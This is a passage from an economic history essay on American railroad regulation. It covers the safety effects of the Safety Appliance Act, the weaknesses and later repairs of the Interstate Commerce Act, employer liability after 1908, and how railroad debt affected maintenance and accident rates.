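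The trial judge told the jury to find for the company. An appeal court agreed. It held that a locomotive was not a "car", that the dining car was not in interstate traffic while it stood empty on a siding, and that each vehicle had an automatic coupler, as the Act required. If this last argument had stood, railroads could have obeyed the law without making their trainmen any safer, because each company could have bought a different automatic coupler and men would still have stepped between the cars.

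The U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* in December 1904. It held that companies could use any couplers that were "effectively interchangeable". The Court pointed out that Congress had known about this problem and had written the test about men going between the cars to deal with it. Johnson won a new trial but no damages.

Congress had already closed the gap while the case was still in the courts. An amendment of March 1903 applied the law to all locomotives and cars on any railroad engaged in interstate commerce, whether or not their couplers were of the same make. It also replaced the vague rule about "sufficient" brakes with a minimum of 50 per cent of the cars in each train. The Commission used its power to raise the minimum to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

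### Law or voluntary adoption?

Railroads had started to fit better couplers and brakes before Congress acted. Aldrich says this began in 1888 and points out that the equipment also made the railroads more productive. Perhaps a quarter of cars had automatic couplers when the Act passed. By 1895, almost three years before the original deadline, the coupling death rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.20, which looks like good evidence for voluntary adoption.

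The yearly figures suggest otherwise. These rates come from McDonald's counts of trainmen and casualties.

| Year | Trainmen | Coupling deaths per thousand | Coupling injuries per thousand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1893 | 179,636 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1896 | 162,876 | 0.96 | 39.6 |
| 1898 | 170,708 | 1.07 | 31.0 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
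| 1901 | 209,043 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The death rate fell by a third between 1893 and 1894. The companies can't have converted enough cars in that time to explain the drop, but a depression had begun and they had laid off a tenth of their trainmen. Aldrich notes that in later decades accidents rose during booms, when railroads were running at full capacity and hiring new men. A slump would have reduced accidents. So neither voluntary adoption nor the new law explains much of the fall by 1895.

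Injuries are a better guide than deaths because there were so many more of them. The injury rate was still 28.3 per thousand in 1899 but had fallen to 11.4 by 1901. Railroads were hiring again by then, so a slump can't explain the fall. It came as the final deadline approached and passed, which also fits the arithmetic of mixed couplers, since most of the benefit would come when the last old cars were gone.

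The rise in deaths after 1902 is harder to explain. A trade journal that McDonald cites suggested that better reporting had hidden some of the improvement. This is plausible, because from 1901 the law required railroads to report their accidents. Traffic was also growing quickly. Even so, the injury rate stayed below a third of its 1893 level.

Most railroads would probably have converted eventually without the Act. They had agreed on a standard, they gained from longer trains, and each company's conversion made the next one more worthwhile. But five years after the Act passed, the Pennsylvania was only halfway through converting, despite its promise, and other companies had never wanted to start. A few stragglers could do a lot of harm, because if a fifth of cars had kept the old coupler, more than a third of couplings would still have involved one. The Act probably helped most by making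 these last companies convert, much as the British Act did with brakes.

The Safety Appliance Act did much less for railroad safety as a whole than for safety in coupling. The death rate among all American railroad workers fell from 2.67 per thousand in 1889 to 2.50 in 1901. By 1901, coupling killed 0.78 per thousand American trainmen, close to the British rate of 0.74. For all other causes, the death rate among British trainmen fell by more than half, from 3.32 to 1.47 per thousand, while the American rate hardly changed, from 6.79 to 6.57. Fewer American trainmen died while braking, but more died in other ways.

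The Act did not address light track, missing signals or exhausted crews. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, part of a federal study from the late 1970s, says that the early safety laws each dealt with one well-defined problem, and that Congress often did this by requiring equipment that already existed. Railroads may also have given up some of the safety benefit of better brakes by running longer and faster trains. The number of railroad employees who died at work rose from 2,793 in 1902 to 4,218 in 1907, slightly faster than the workforce grew.

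Coffin credited the Safety Appliance Act with saving more than a thousand lives in 1897. He compared all employee deaths that year with the total around the time the Act passed. This comparison does not adjust for the depression, and by his own account the railroads had equipped fewer than half their cars.

### How many deaths did the delay cause?

The fall in the two kinds of death that the Act addressed gives a rough upper estimate of the deaths caused by each year of delay. Between the first figures in Aldrich's table and 1901, coupling deaths fell by 0.95 per thousand trainmen and braking deaths by 1.22, or 2.17 together. There were between about 158,000 and 209,000 trainmen in the years 1893 to 1901, so the fall amounts to between 340 and 450 deaths a year. By this upper estimate, the extension from January 1898 to August 1900 caused about 1,000 deaths.

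This estimate is almost certainly too high. It attributes the whole fall in coupling deaths to the equipment, but British coupling deaths also fell by about a fifth, even though Parliament had dropped the clause on couplings from its own Act. It starts from an unusually high coupling death rate, since the rate a year later was a third lower. It also assumes that no car had the new equipment during the extension, although two-thirds already had the new couplers by mid-1898. Some of the men the equipment saved may also have died in other accidents on the same railroads.

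A more careful estimate compares the extension with the period just after it. If the 1901 death rate from coupling had applied from January 1898, about 100 fewer trainmen would have died coupling cars. There are no yearly figures for braking, but if the death rate from braking during the extension was still as high as in 1895, lowering it to the 1901 level would have saved about 190 more lives, for a total of roughly 300. The same comparison for coupling injuries, which requires no assumption about braking, suggests that about 6,000 more trainmen were hurt than if the companies had met the original deadline.

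## United States, 1869–1920: market power and the Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, mainly to stop unfair railroad rates, but the Commission couldn't set a binding rate until 1906. The Safety Appliance Act passed in 1893, and its rules on couplers took full effect in 1900. A fair rate was much harder to define than a safe coupler, because most of a railroad's costs couldn't be assigned to any particular shipment.

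### Twice the price for half the distance

Suppose a railroad runs 200 miles between two cities, with a farming town halfway. A rival line connects the cities but doesn't serve the town. Each month the railroad carries 50,000 tons of through freight between the cities and 30,000 tons of local freight between the town and one of them. Carrying a ton of through freight costs 10 cents. Carrying a ton of local freight costs 6 cents, more than half as much, because loading and unloading cost the same whatever the distance. The railroad also needs $10,000 a month for upkeep and interest.

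Competition has pushed the through rate down to 15 cents. That leaves 5 cents a ton after running costs, or $2,500 a month. The other $7,500 has to come from local freight, so the railroad has to charge 31 cents a ton for it. The farmers pay about twice as much per ton as the city merchants for half the distance. The table compares this with three alternatives, assuming total traffic stays the same unless the railroad gives up the through freight.

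| | Through rate | Local rate | Left for upkeep and interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railroad charges more for the short haul | 15 cents | 31 cents | $10,000 |
| Railroad gives up the through freight | none | about 39 cents | $10,000 |
| Railroad cuts the local rate to match | 15 cents | 15 cents | $5,200 |
| Both railroads raise the through rate | 21 cents | 21 cents | $10,000 |

Hadley defended this rate discrimination because a railroad needed both high local rates and through traffic carried at low rates. In the example, the farmers would pay more if the railroad lost the through freight. But nothing obliged the railroad to stop at 31 cents. In a town with no other railroad, it could raise the rate to the point where farmers would haul their grain by wagon instead.

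A law against charging more for the shorter haul could ruin the railroad if its rival kept the through rate at 15 cents. But if the rival also served towns along its own route and had to obey the same law, both companies would have reason to raise their through rates. At 21 cents, the farmers would save 10 cents a ton and the city merchants would pay 6 cents more. Phenomenal World's *Developmental Tracks* (2025) quotes a similar recommendation from Alpheus Stickney, a Minnesota railroad man, who wanted legislatures to reduce the rates that were too high and leave companies free to raise the ones that were too low.

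Railroads also discriminated between customers in the same place. A company as large as Standard Oil could threaten to send its oil by another line, so railroads secretly refunded part of what it paid. Its smaller competitors paid the full rate and often didn't know anyone was paying less.

### Why the pools broke down

Railroads tried to end rate wars by agreeing on prices, but each had a strong incentive to cheat. Suppose two railroads agree to charge 25 cents a ton. Each carries 50,000 tons a month at a running cost of 10 cents a ton, which leaves it $7,500. If one secretly rebates 3 cents a ton to its customers and takes 20,000 tons from the other, it is left with $8,400 a month and its rival with $4,500. The rival eventually finds out and cuts its own rates.

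A pool removed much of this incentive by dividing the revenue in fixed shares. If the two railroads split their revenue equally, the cheat would receive $11,450 and spend $7,000 running its trains. It would have $4,450 left, much less than if it had kept to the agreement.

But a member could conceal its traffic or refuse to hand over the money, and the courts wouldn't enforce the agreement. Members also had to renegotiate their shares periodically, and one that had taken extra traffic could demand a larger share. In the 2012 symposium *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act* (Kearney, Speta and colleagues), the law professor Randal Picker cites an 1878 newspaper report on a proposed pool around the New York Central. According to the report, some railroad men thought the pool would help a great deal if the members kept to it, but few expected them to.

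The railroads therefore wanted a legally enforceable cartel, which only a government could give them. Many of their customers wanted the government to restrain the railroads.

### Massachusetts investigates, Illinois sets rates

Massachusetts created a railroad commission in 1869, and Charles Francis Adams soon became its leading member. The commission could investigate complaints and accidents, demand information and publish its findings, but it couldn't order companies to change their rates or equipment. Adams thought well-informed public opinion would usually be enough.

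The best-known test of Adams's approach came on 26 August 1871, when an express on the Eastern Railroad ran into the back of a local train standing at Revere, just outside Boston, killing twenty-nine people. Trains were running late on a busy Saturday evening, and the company relied on its timetable and rule book to keep them apart, without using the telegraph to locate them. Adams's commission investigated, criticised the company's management and pressed the state's railroad managers to agree on better operating rules. The collision seems to have hastened the use of air brakes and the telegraph in Massachusetts, though it is hard to separate the commission's influence from the shock of the deaths.

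Illinois gave its regulators more power. An 1871 law banned rate discrimination, but the state's supreme court struck it down in 1873 because it banned reasonable differences in rates as well as unjust ones. Voters then removed the chief justice, and the legislature passed a new law requiring the state's railroad commission to draw up maximum rates. Courts had to treat these rates as reasonable unless a company proved otherwise.

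The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, argues that the two kinds of commission differed little in practice. It quotes a Senate committee's finding that railroad managers in Massachusetts obeyed their commission out of self-interest. That may be right about Massachusetts, where managers could expect the legislature to act if they ignored Adams. It is less convincing as a general rule, because the Great Northern of Ireland ignored the British inspectors' advice about brakes for eleven years.

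Stronger legal powers didn't guarantee independence either. American Heritage quotes a critic who wrote in 1895 that California's commission, created to control one railroad, had been that railroad's "apologist and defender" throughout its existence. Adams himself left his own commission in 1879 to work for the railroads, first as an arbitrator of disputes between members of a railroad pool and from 1884 as president of the Union Pacific.

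### *Munn* and *Wabash*

*Munn v. Illinois* (1877) established that states could control railroad rates, although the case itself concerned grain warehouses. Illinois had capped what Chicago warehouses could charge for storing grain, and one firm argued that this took its property without due process of law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap, holding that someone who puts property to a use in which the public has an interest "must submit to be controlled by the public for the common good". On the same day it upheld several states' railroad rate laws.

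Legally, a railroad was a common carrier, a transport business that had to serve all customers on reasonable terms. *Munn* let legislatures decide what was reasonable. The Supreme Court later limited this power by striking down rates so low that they amounted to confiscation.

In *Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Illinois couldn't regulate a shipment to another state, even for the part of the journey inside Illinois, because the Constitution gave Congress control of interstate commerce. The railroad had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer New York. Illinois had prosecuted it for charging more for the shorter haul.

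After *Wabash*, a state could still regulate shipments within its own borders, but only Congress could regulate the rates on grain going east or manufactured goods coming west. American Heritage exaggerates when it says that the decision left the states, for practical purposes, unable to regulate railroads at all.

Congress had begun work on railroad regulation before *Wabash*. A Senate committee reported early in 1886 that ordinary lawsuits couldn't control the railroads, partly because they cost too much for most shippers. The political scientists Poole and Rosenthal note that the House voted on regulation before the decision and again in January 1887, on a compromise bill that Senate and House negotiators had agreed on. *Wabash* made it much harder for Congress to put off legislation again, because it removed the states as an alternative, but it doesn't explain why Congress chose that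 compromise.

### What Congress promised in 1887

The Interstate Commerce Act became law in February 1887. It created a five-member commission that could investigate railroads, hear complaints and order companies to stop breaking the law. But a company could ignore an order until the Commission persuaded a court to enforce it.

| The 1887 Act | What went wrong | Main repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rates had to be "reasonable and just" | The Commission could reject a rate but not set a new one | Power to set maximum rates (1906) |
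| No higher charge for a shorter haul over the same line in "substantially similar" circumstances | The Supreme Court held that competition could make the circumstances different | Congress removed the phrase (1910) |
| Companies had to publish their rates and could not give unfair preferences | Secret rebates continued | Stronger penalties for departing from the published rate (1903) |
| No pooling | Railroads formed associations to agree on rates instead | Pooling allowed with the Commission's approval (1920) |
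| The Commission could order companies to obey | Orders had no force until a court enforced them | Orders took effect unless a court suspended them (1906) |

In Kearney and colleagues' symposium, the legal historian James Ely calls the Act "an untidy compromise" between very different House and Senate bills. He points out that Congress didn't decide whether it wanted more or less competition among railroads. It banned pools, which restrained competition, but it also required companies to charge reasonable rates, and competition sometimes made that impossible.

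### Three defeats in 1897

For its first ten years, the Commission often told a railroad what it should charge after finding a rate unreasonable. In *ICC v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway* (1897), the Supreme Court held that Congress had never given the Commission the power to set rates. The Court said that Congress could give an agency this power but would have to do so clearly. After the ruling, if the Commission rejected a rate of 50 cents, the railroad could try 48 cents, and the shipper would have to begin another case.

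In *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway*, the town of Troy complained that it paid more than Montgomery for goods that travelled through Troy to get there. The Supreme Court ruled against Troy because competition at Montgomery meant the circumstances were not "substantially similar". Competition was the usual reason a long haul cost less, so the ruling let railroads avoid the long-and-short-haul clause in exactly the situation farmers complained about.

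The Court also confirmed that a company challenging an order could bring new evidence to court. A railroad therefore didn't have to make its full case to the Commission, and the Commission's investigation could become little more than a preliminary step before the court case.

The third decision, *United States v. Trans-Missouri Freight Association*, went against the railroads. After the 1887 Act banned pools, companies set rates through associations that didn't share revenue. The Court held, five to four, that these agreements broke the Sherman Act of 1890, which banned contracts in restraint of trade. The association argued that its rates were reasonable, but the Court said this made no difference.

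In practice it changed very little. In 1902 the Commission reported that the associations still existed and worked much as before, and that it was hard to see how the railroads could operate without some cooperation. By then Morgan and other bankers were also reducing competition through mergers.

Ely blames Congress more than the Court for the Commission's weakness, because the Court had left Congress free to pass a stronger law. Congress took nine years to do so. In the meantime, the Commission complained in 1903 that it could investigate and report but could not decide what rate was reasonable, and that its orders were not binding.

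### The repairs of 1903, 1906 and 1910

The Elkins Act of 1903 strengthened the ban on rebates and made any departure from the published rate an offence. Railroads had good reason to want this, because a rebate might win traffic for one company, but once its competitors matched it, every company earned less from the traffic it carried.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Commission power to set a maximum rate after a complaint. Previously, the Commission had to ask a court to enforce its orders, and delay helped the railroads because they could keep charging the disputed rate. Now a railroad that disagreed had to ask a court to suspend the order, and it usually had to obey while it appealed.

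The Hepburn Act also barred railroads from carrying goods that they had produced or had an interest in. Several eastern railroads owned coal mines, and independent mine owners had to ship their coal on the same lines. A railroad could favour its own mine by giving it more cars or by charging competing mines high rates. Even if its own mine was charged the same high rate, the money stayed within the business, while an independent mine had to pay the rate in full. Congress exempted timber after the industry lobbied for it.

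In 1909 the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a mining company didn't count as having an interest in its coal, so a railroad could own its mines through a separate company. Wilson (2019), in *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures*, is relieved that the courts read the ban narrowly, and argues that the Sherman Act was enough to deal with abuses. She cites an economist who predicted in 1913 that independent mine owners would probably form a cartel of their own. The government used the ban almost entirely against railroads that carried anthracite, a hard coal, and even they could often avoid it, so this history is little evidence of how a well-enforced ban would have worked.

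In 1910 the Mann-Elkins Act removed the phrase that had undermined the short-haul clause, though the Commission could still allow exceptions. The Act also let the Commission suspend a proposed rate increase while investigating it. Until then, a shipper might have to pay the new rate for months before the Commission ruled.

Illinois passed its first law against rate discrimination in 1871. A federal regulator could not set maximum rates until 1906, 35 years later, and had no effective short-haul rule until 1910, 39 years later. Those dates were 19 and 23 years after the Interstate Commerce Act. Most of the delay was in regulating shipments that crossed state lines. For shipments within the state, Illinois had a law for setting maximum rates by 1873, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877.

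### Who wanted the Commission?

According to the older account, farmers, small merchants and other customers forced regulation on the railroads. Plenty of evidence supports this. John Reagan of Texas, who led the campaign in the House, warned that a few railroad magnates would reduce the public to "serfdom, poverty and vassalage". Farmers had been demanding railroad laws since the 1870s, and many of the states that passed them were agricultural.

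In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads themselves were the most important supporters of federal regulation. Pools had failed, state laws conflicted, and a friendly federal commission might keep rates stable. In 1884 a vice-president of the Pennsylvania Railroad wrote that most railroads "would be delighted" with a commission that guaranteed them 6 per cent dividends. Chauncey Depew, a lawyer for the New York Central, also came to think that regulation was necessary for both the railroads and the public.

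These statements show that some managers wanted a particular kind of regulation. But the 1887 Act guaranteed no dividends and banned the pools that many railroads hoped to make enforceable. In *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted*, a 2025 law journal article, Buck accepts that railroads influenced the legislation but points out that they would have preferred a much weaker Commission than they eventually got. Kolko's account fits the Elkins Act better than the 1887 Act, since both the railroads and their smaller customers had reason to dislike rebates.

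In 1892 Charles Perkins, the president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy, wanted to get the Commission abolished. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became Attorney General a few months later, advised him against trying in a letter that December. Olney wrote that the courts had limited the Commission's powers and that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He argued that it satisfied the public's demand for regulation and could protect the railroads from harsher laws. He also expected that it would come to see things more as the railroads did as it got older. The letter is often cited as proof that the railroads controlled the Commission.

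The letter shows that a well-informed railroad lawyer thought the Commission could be useful to the companies in 1892. It also suggests how regulators can become sympathetic to an industry without taking bribes. But it doesn't show that the railroads created the Commission, since Olney was writing nearly six years after the Act. His correspondent wanted the Commission abolished, which doesn't fit Kolko's argument well. The letter also doesn't show that Olney's prediction came true. In 1906 Congress gave the Commission the power he had thought it lacked, which it then used against the companies.

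Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989), in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, explain the Act as a bargain among interests. They argue that the outcome depended on how well each interest was represented in Congress, especially on the committees that could block a bill. The House and Senate represented these interests differently, and a bill needed a majority in both. This helps to explain why the Act combined Reagan's ban on pooling with the commission the Senate wanted.

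The short-haul clause shows how such a bargain could help both farmers and railroads. In the example above, two railroads charge 21 cents for both through and local freight. If one cuts its through rate to 20 cents to win business, it must also cut its local rate, which costs it $300 a month on freight it would have carried anyway. The clause therefore makes a rate war more expensive to start. The town gets cheaper local freight and the railroads get steadier through rates, both at the expense of the city merchants.

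*The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, a companion paper by the same economists, examined railroad share prices and concluded that the public-interest and private-interest explanations were complementary. The bargain account seems the best of the three for the 1887 Act, but it fits 1906 less well, when the railroads mostly fought against giving the Commission power to set rates and lost.

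### Did rate control starve the railroads?

In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), the historian Albro Martin made the best-known argument that the Commission's rate regulation harmed the railroads. Wages and prices were rising when the Commission got its new powers, and it refused to let the railroads raise their rates enough to keep up. It turned down general increases in 1911 and most of another in July 1914, before allowing more that December. Martin thought investors stopped providing the money the railroads needed for track, yards and equipment. When the First World War brought a surge of traffic, the system jammed, and the federal government took it over in December 1917.

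A railroad with revenue of $1 million, running costs of $600,000 and interest of $300,000 has $100,000 left for its shareholders and for new investment. If running costs rise by 10 per cent and rates stay the same, only $40,000 is left. A short delay in raising rates can therefore cut profits sharply.

This part of the argument is sound, but it is harder to say how much investment the Commission prevented. The country already had most of the railroad lines it needed, so construction would have slowed anyway. Many railroads had also been heavily indebted since the 1890s. After the panic of 1893, about a quarter of the country's mileage was in receivership. The Commission had very little power then, so high debt and overbuilding could ruin railroads without strict regulation.

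Wilson and Frazier (2026), in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, make different criticisms. Both argue against new regulation, Wilson of large technology companies and Frazier of AI. Wilson mainly argues that the Commission harmed the railroads' customers. Her best example is from the 1960s, when the Southern Railway developed a more efficient car and wanted to cut its grain rates by 60 per cent. The Commission would allow a cut of only 53.5 per cent, to protect barge operators, and customers paid the higher rate for four years while the case went through the courts.

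Wilson's example is a bad decision that kept a rate too high, whereas Martin argues that the Commission kept rates too low. An agency that has to approve every rate can make both mistakes, perhaps at different times, but Wilson's example doesn't support the claim that rate control left the railroads short of capital before 1920.

Frazier thinks the Safety Appliance Act succeeded because it dealt with a specific, proven harm, while the Commission's broader control of rates led to confusion, capture by the industry and eventually deregulation. The comparison is useful because it is easy to tell whether a coupler joins automatically, whereas the Commission had to judge thousands of rates. However, Frazier says the Commission was responsible for setting reasonable rates from 1887. It had no power to do so until 1906, so its earlier failures are better evidence against weak regulation than against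 rate control.

The claim that the railroads captured the Commission is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it starved them of revenue, since a commission they controlled would hardly have refused their requests for higher rates. Capture better describes later decades, when the Commission also regulated trucking and often protected existing companies from competition.

Congress changed course in the Transportation Act of 1920, which also returned the railroads to their owners. Congress told the Commission to set rates that would give efficiently managed railroads a fair return on their property. The Commission could now set minimum as well as maximum rates, which allowed it to stop rate wars. It also controlled the building and closing of lines. These powers were much closer to what the Pennsylvania's vice-president had wanted in 1884, but they came 36 years later, and trucks soon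 began to take the railroads' most valuable freight. Buck considers trucking the main cause of the railroads' later decline, although he accepts that slow regulatory decisions made it worse.

### The case for rate control

*Developmental Tracks* argues that state and federal rate control helped to industrialise the Midwest. High local rates made it expensive to move coal and timber within a state, while low through rates brought in manufactured goods from the east. In 1886 a machinist from Des Moines told a Senate committee that eastern companies could send their products almost anywhere in Iowa for less than it cost to send local products between Iowa towns. He and other witnesses wanted cheaper local freight so that Iowa could build its own factories. In the example of the two cities, a uniform rate of 21 cents would make local freight cheaper.

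Midwestern factories employed about 125,000 people in 1860, more than 1.1 million in 1900 and more than 2.2 million in 1920. The region's share of American manufacturing jobs rose from 11 to 25 per cent. But most of these jobs were added before the Commission could set rates or enforce the short-haul clause effectively. State laws may have helped earlier, since they covered the local rates that Iowa's manufacturers complained about. The Midwest also had coal, fertile land, access to the Great Lakes and a fast-growing population, so it would probably have industrialised to some extent anyway.

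Buck defends rate control as public-utility law, which imposes duties on industries that can't have healthy competition. The owners can still make a profit, but they must serve everyone on fair terms. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of fixed costs, because a second railroad may ruin both companies without helping a town that only one of them serves. But it depends on regulators who can tell a fair rate from an unfair one and decide soon enough for the ruling to be useful.

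Thomas Merrill, another contributor to the symposium by Kearney and colleagues, doubts the Commission did this very often. Companies had to file their rates publicly, but he says nearly all the filings went unread. He thinks this gave the public an "illusion of comprehensive regulation" while the companies still made most of the decisions. But he credits the system with ending secret rebates. Because the law required companies to charge exactly the rates they published, an investigator could prove a violation by comparing the published rate with the bill, without deciding whether the rate was fair.

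## After 1900: the price of an accident, and whether finances affect safety

The Safety Appliance Act forced railroads to buy better couplers and brakes, but it left them to decide how much to spend on protecting workers from most other dangers, and they had little financial reason to spend much. According to Aldrich, a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200 until 1908, and about $2,000 after Congress passed a new law that year on employers' liability (their legal duty to pay for workers' injuries).

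People had wanted to make railroads pay for accidents long before that. In 1853 a series of wrecks killed 234 people, and the *Railroad Record* called for heavy damages against careless companies. *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (Savage 1998) quotes the *Record*'s argument that "Corporations have no souls, but they have pockets". Passengers and their families could often win such damages, but workers usually couldn't.

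### Why workers rarely won damages

An injured worker had to prove negligence, and the company could then use any of three defences. One was the fellow-servant rule, under which the company owed him nothing if another employee had caused the accident. The leading American case was *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Rail Road* (1842). Nicholas Farwell, a locomotive driver, lost his right hand in a derailment after a switchman left the points in the wrong position. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts ruled against him, reasoning that the pay for dangerous work already compensated workers for the risk, and that they were well placed to watch each other for carelessness.

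Neither argument suited a large railroad. A driver couldn't watch a switchman miles down the line, and a man who needed a job had no power to bargain over its dangers. A railroad also did almost everything through its employees, so the rule covered most of the ways it could injure one of them.

Under assumption of risk, the company owed nothing if the worker had known about the danger and stayed in the job. Anyone who had worked with link-and-pin couplers for a week knew they were dangerous. Under contributory negligence, a worker lost his whole claim if his carelessness had contributed to the accident, even if the company was mostly to blame. Rule books often prohibited going between moving cars, although men could hardly couple them otherwise, so a company could often show that an injured man had broken a rule.

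Aldrich cites surveys from about 1900 which found that families received any compensation for only about half of all workers who died in accidents. The average payment was about half a year's pay.

### What changed in 1908

Congress first tried to change these rules in 1906, but the Supreme Court struck that law down because it also covered workers outside interstate commerce. The Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908 applied only to railroad workers in interstate commerce.

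| Defence | What the company argued | After the 1908 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fellow-servant rule | Another employee caused the accident | No longer a defence |
| Contributory negligence | The worker was partly to blame | Reduced his damages in proportion to his share of the blame |
| Assumption of risk | He knew the danger and accepted it | No defence if the company's breach of a safety law had contributed; otherwise it survived until 1939 |

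A worker who lost $4,000 in an accident that was one-quarter his own fault would previously have received nothing. He could now receive $3,000, but he still had to prove that the company had been negligent.

Suppose a safety device costs a railroad $10,000 and saves ten lives each year. If each death costs the company $200, the device saves it $2,000, so the company loses $8,000 a year. If each death costs $2,000, the device saves $20,000 and the company gains $10,000. The company breaks even at $1,000 a death. But even after 1908, a device that cost the same and saved only four lives a year would have lost the company money.

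The same arithmetic suggests that a liability law couldn't easily have replaced the Safety Appliance Act. Couplers and brakes saved at most about 450 lives a year, which would have saved the railroads $90,000 at the old price per death and $900,000 at the new one. The railroads' lobbyists put the cost of the equipment at $25 million or more, and 5 per cent interest on $25 million is $1.25 million a year. Coupling injuries also fell by about 7,000 a year, and if each had cost the companies $50, the total savings at the new price would have matched the interest. But a company that converted its cars when others didn't would have received little of this benefit.

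### Why deaths fell after 1910

Aldrich reports that the death rate among railroad workers fell steadily after 1910. It was 2.50 per thousand in 1901. By 1920 it was 395 per billion hours worked, or about 1 per thousand for someone working 2,500 hours a year. Shorter hours explain part of that fall, but if the men of 1901 worked 3,000 hours a year, the death rate per hour also fell by about half.

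| | 1890 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee deaths per billion hours worked | no data | no data | 395 | 249 | 210 |
| Employee injuries per billion hours worked | no data | no data | 26,790 | 9,397 | 7,054 |
| Passenger deaths per billion passenger-miles | 24.1 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Trespasser deaths per billion train-miles | 4,111 | 3,875 | 1,073 | 1,407 | 1,519 |

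Aldrich mostly credits the higher cost of accidents, which the states also raised in other industries. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay a fixed amount for every injury regardless of fault. Large companies then set up safety departments and put guards on their machines. Small companies improved less, and Aldrich points out that their insurance premiums depended little on how many accidents they had. This is good evidence that the cost of accidents mattered, although small companies may also have had less money and expertise.

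The Chicago and North Western started the first railroad "Safety First" programme in 1910, two years after the liability law. Such programmes trained workers and encouraged safe habits. But the injury rate fell fastest in the 1920s, after the government required every large railroad to adopt one in 1918. That order may be part of why the programmes worked, and the companies may also have hoped that the programmes would prevent stricter laws.

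New safety rules are another possible explanation. From 1907 Congress limited train crews to 16 hours' work at a stretch, and from 1911 it required boiler inspections. Savage reports that deaths and injuries from boiler failures fell by 90 per cent in the next 18 years, and calls such failures a leading cause of employee casualties. Aldrich thinks the rules of this period had little effect overall because they dealt with fairly minor risks. He also mentions lower labour turnover, which meant fewer inexperienced men.

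The figures for passengers support the view that safety for workers had been held back because their accidents cost the railroads little. Passengers could already sue, and their death rate more than halved between 1890 and 1910, whereas the death rate for all railroad workers barely changed between 1889 and 1901. But passengers' deaths kept falling quickly after 1910, even though the 1908 Act had not changed what those deaths cost the railroads. Steel carriages and better signals were making everybody safer. Even deaths among trespassers, who had hardly any legal claim on the railroads, fell by more than 70 per cent in ten years. The Act probably contributed a good deal to the fall in workers' deaths, but these figures can't show how much.

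### How debt could affect safety

Because interest was a fixed charge, a railroad short of money would probably put off repairs before it missed an interest payment, as suggested earlier. Economists have added two arguments. The first is that safety spending is unusually easy to cut. A company has contracts with its lenders, suppliers and workers, but it is rarely bound by contract to replace worn valves on a schedule. Cutting safety spending also saves money immediately, while the accident it might cause may never happen.

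The other argument concerns limited liability, which means shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a railroad is worth $10 million and owes $9.5 million, so its shareholders own the other $500,000. By putting off repairs it can pay them an extra $100,000, but this adds a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost $3 million. The expected cost of the accident is $300,000, so the repairs are worth doing. But the shareholders can lose only $500,000, so their expected loss is $50,000 and they gain by skipping the repairs. If the railroad had no debt, they would bear the whole loss and would want the repairs done.

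Debt can also make a company more careful. Lenders may watch it more closely than scattered shareholders do. Managers don't want an accident to bankrupt the company and cost them their jobs, and shareholders often keep something after a reorganisation, so they still have a reason to avoid accidents. A buyer will also pay less for a railroad with worn-out track, which gives the owners a reason to maintain it. In theory, then, debt could make a company either more or less dangerous.

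### Loss-making railroads in the 1960s

According to Savage's summary, the economist Devra Golbe compared collisions and derailments with net income at ninety of the larger American railroads between 1963 and 1967, measuring both per ton-mile. Railroads that were losing money had accident rates two-thirds higher than profitable ones. Among those losing money, the railroads with bigger losses had more accidents.

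Other evidence from that decade fits her result. Several large railroads in the East and Midwest were heading for bankruptcy and put off track maintenance. The rate of accidents caused by track defects doubled between 1966 and 1974, and injury rates among employees rose by 75 per cent between 1960 and 1970. Heavier freight cars also broke more rails, so deferred maintenance wasn't the only cause.

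Golbe's comparison shows a connection between losses and accidents, but it is hard to be sure that the losses caused the accidents. Accidents cost money, and bad management can lead to both. A loss-making railroad might also do more shunting in yards, where most collisions and derailments happen. Still, the maintenance backlog is a clear way that a shortage of money could have caused many of these accidents.

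### Indebted railroads in the Depression

Schiffman (2001), in *Shattered Rails, Ruined Credit*, studied maintenance spending directly. He used the annual accounts of the larger American railroads from 1929 to 1940, excluding those controlled by another railroad. Across the industry, revenue fell by half between 1929 and 1933, while interest rose from 9 to 19 per cent of revenue. He estimated how much each company would normally have changed its maintenance spending as its revenue changed, then checked whether debt made a difference.

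Debt held back spending on track maintenance in depression years, mainly at small railroads. When a small railroad's fixed charges took 10 percentage points more of its revenue than average, its growth in track maintenance spending was 5.7 percentage points lower. Large railroads' debts made no difference to their track maintenance. But in depression years, growth in track maintenance was 16 percentage points higher at large railroads in receivership, which had stopped paying much of their interest, than at other large railroads. Federal loans that helped railroads avoid receivership did not increase maintenance.

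Indebted railroads cut maintenance of track more than maintenance of cars and locomotives. Schiffman explains that federal inspectors could order defective cars and locomotives out of service, lenders who had financed the equipment required the company to maintain it, and customers could see its condition. A bad stretch of track might be miles from anyone who could complain. The difference suggests that inspection can protect some safety spending even when a company has very little money.

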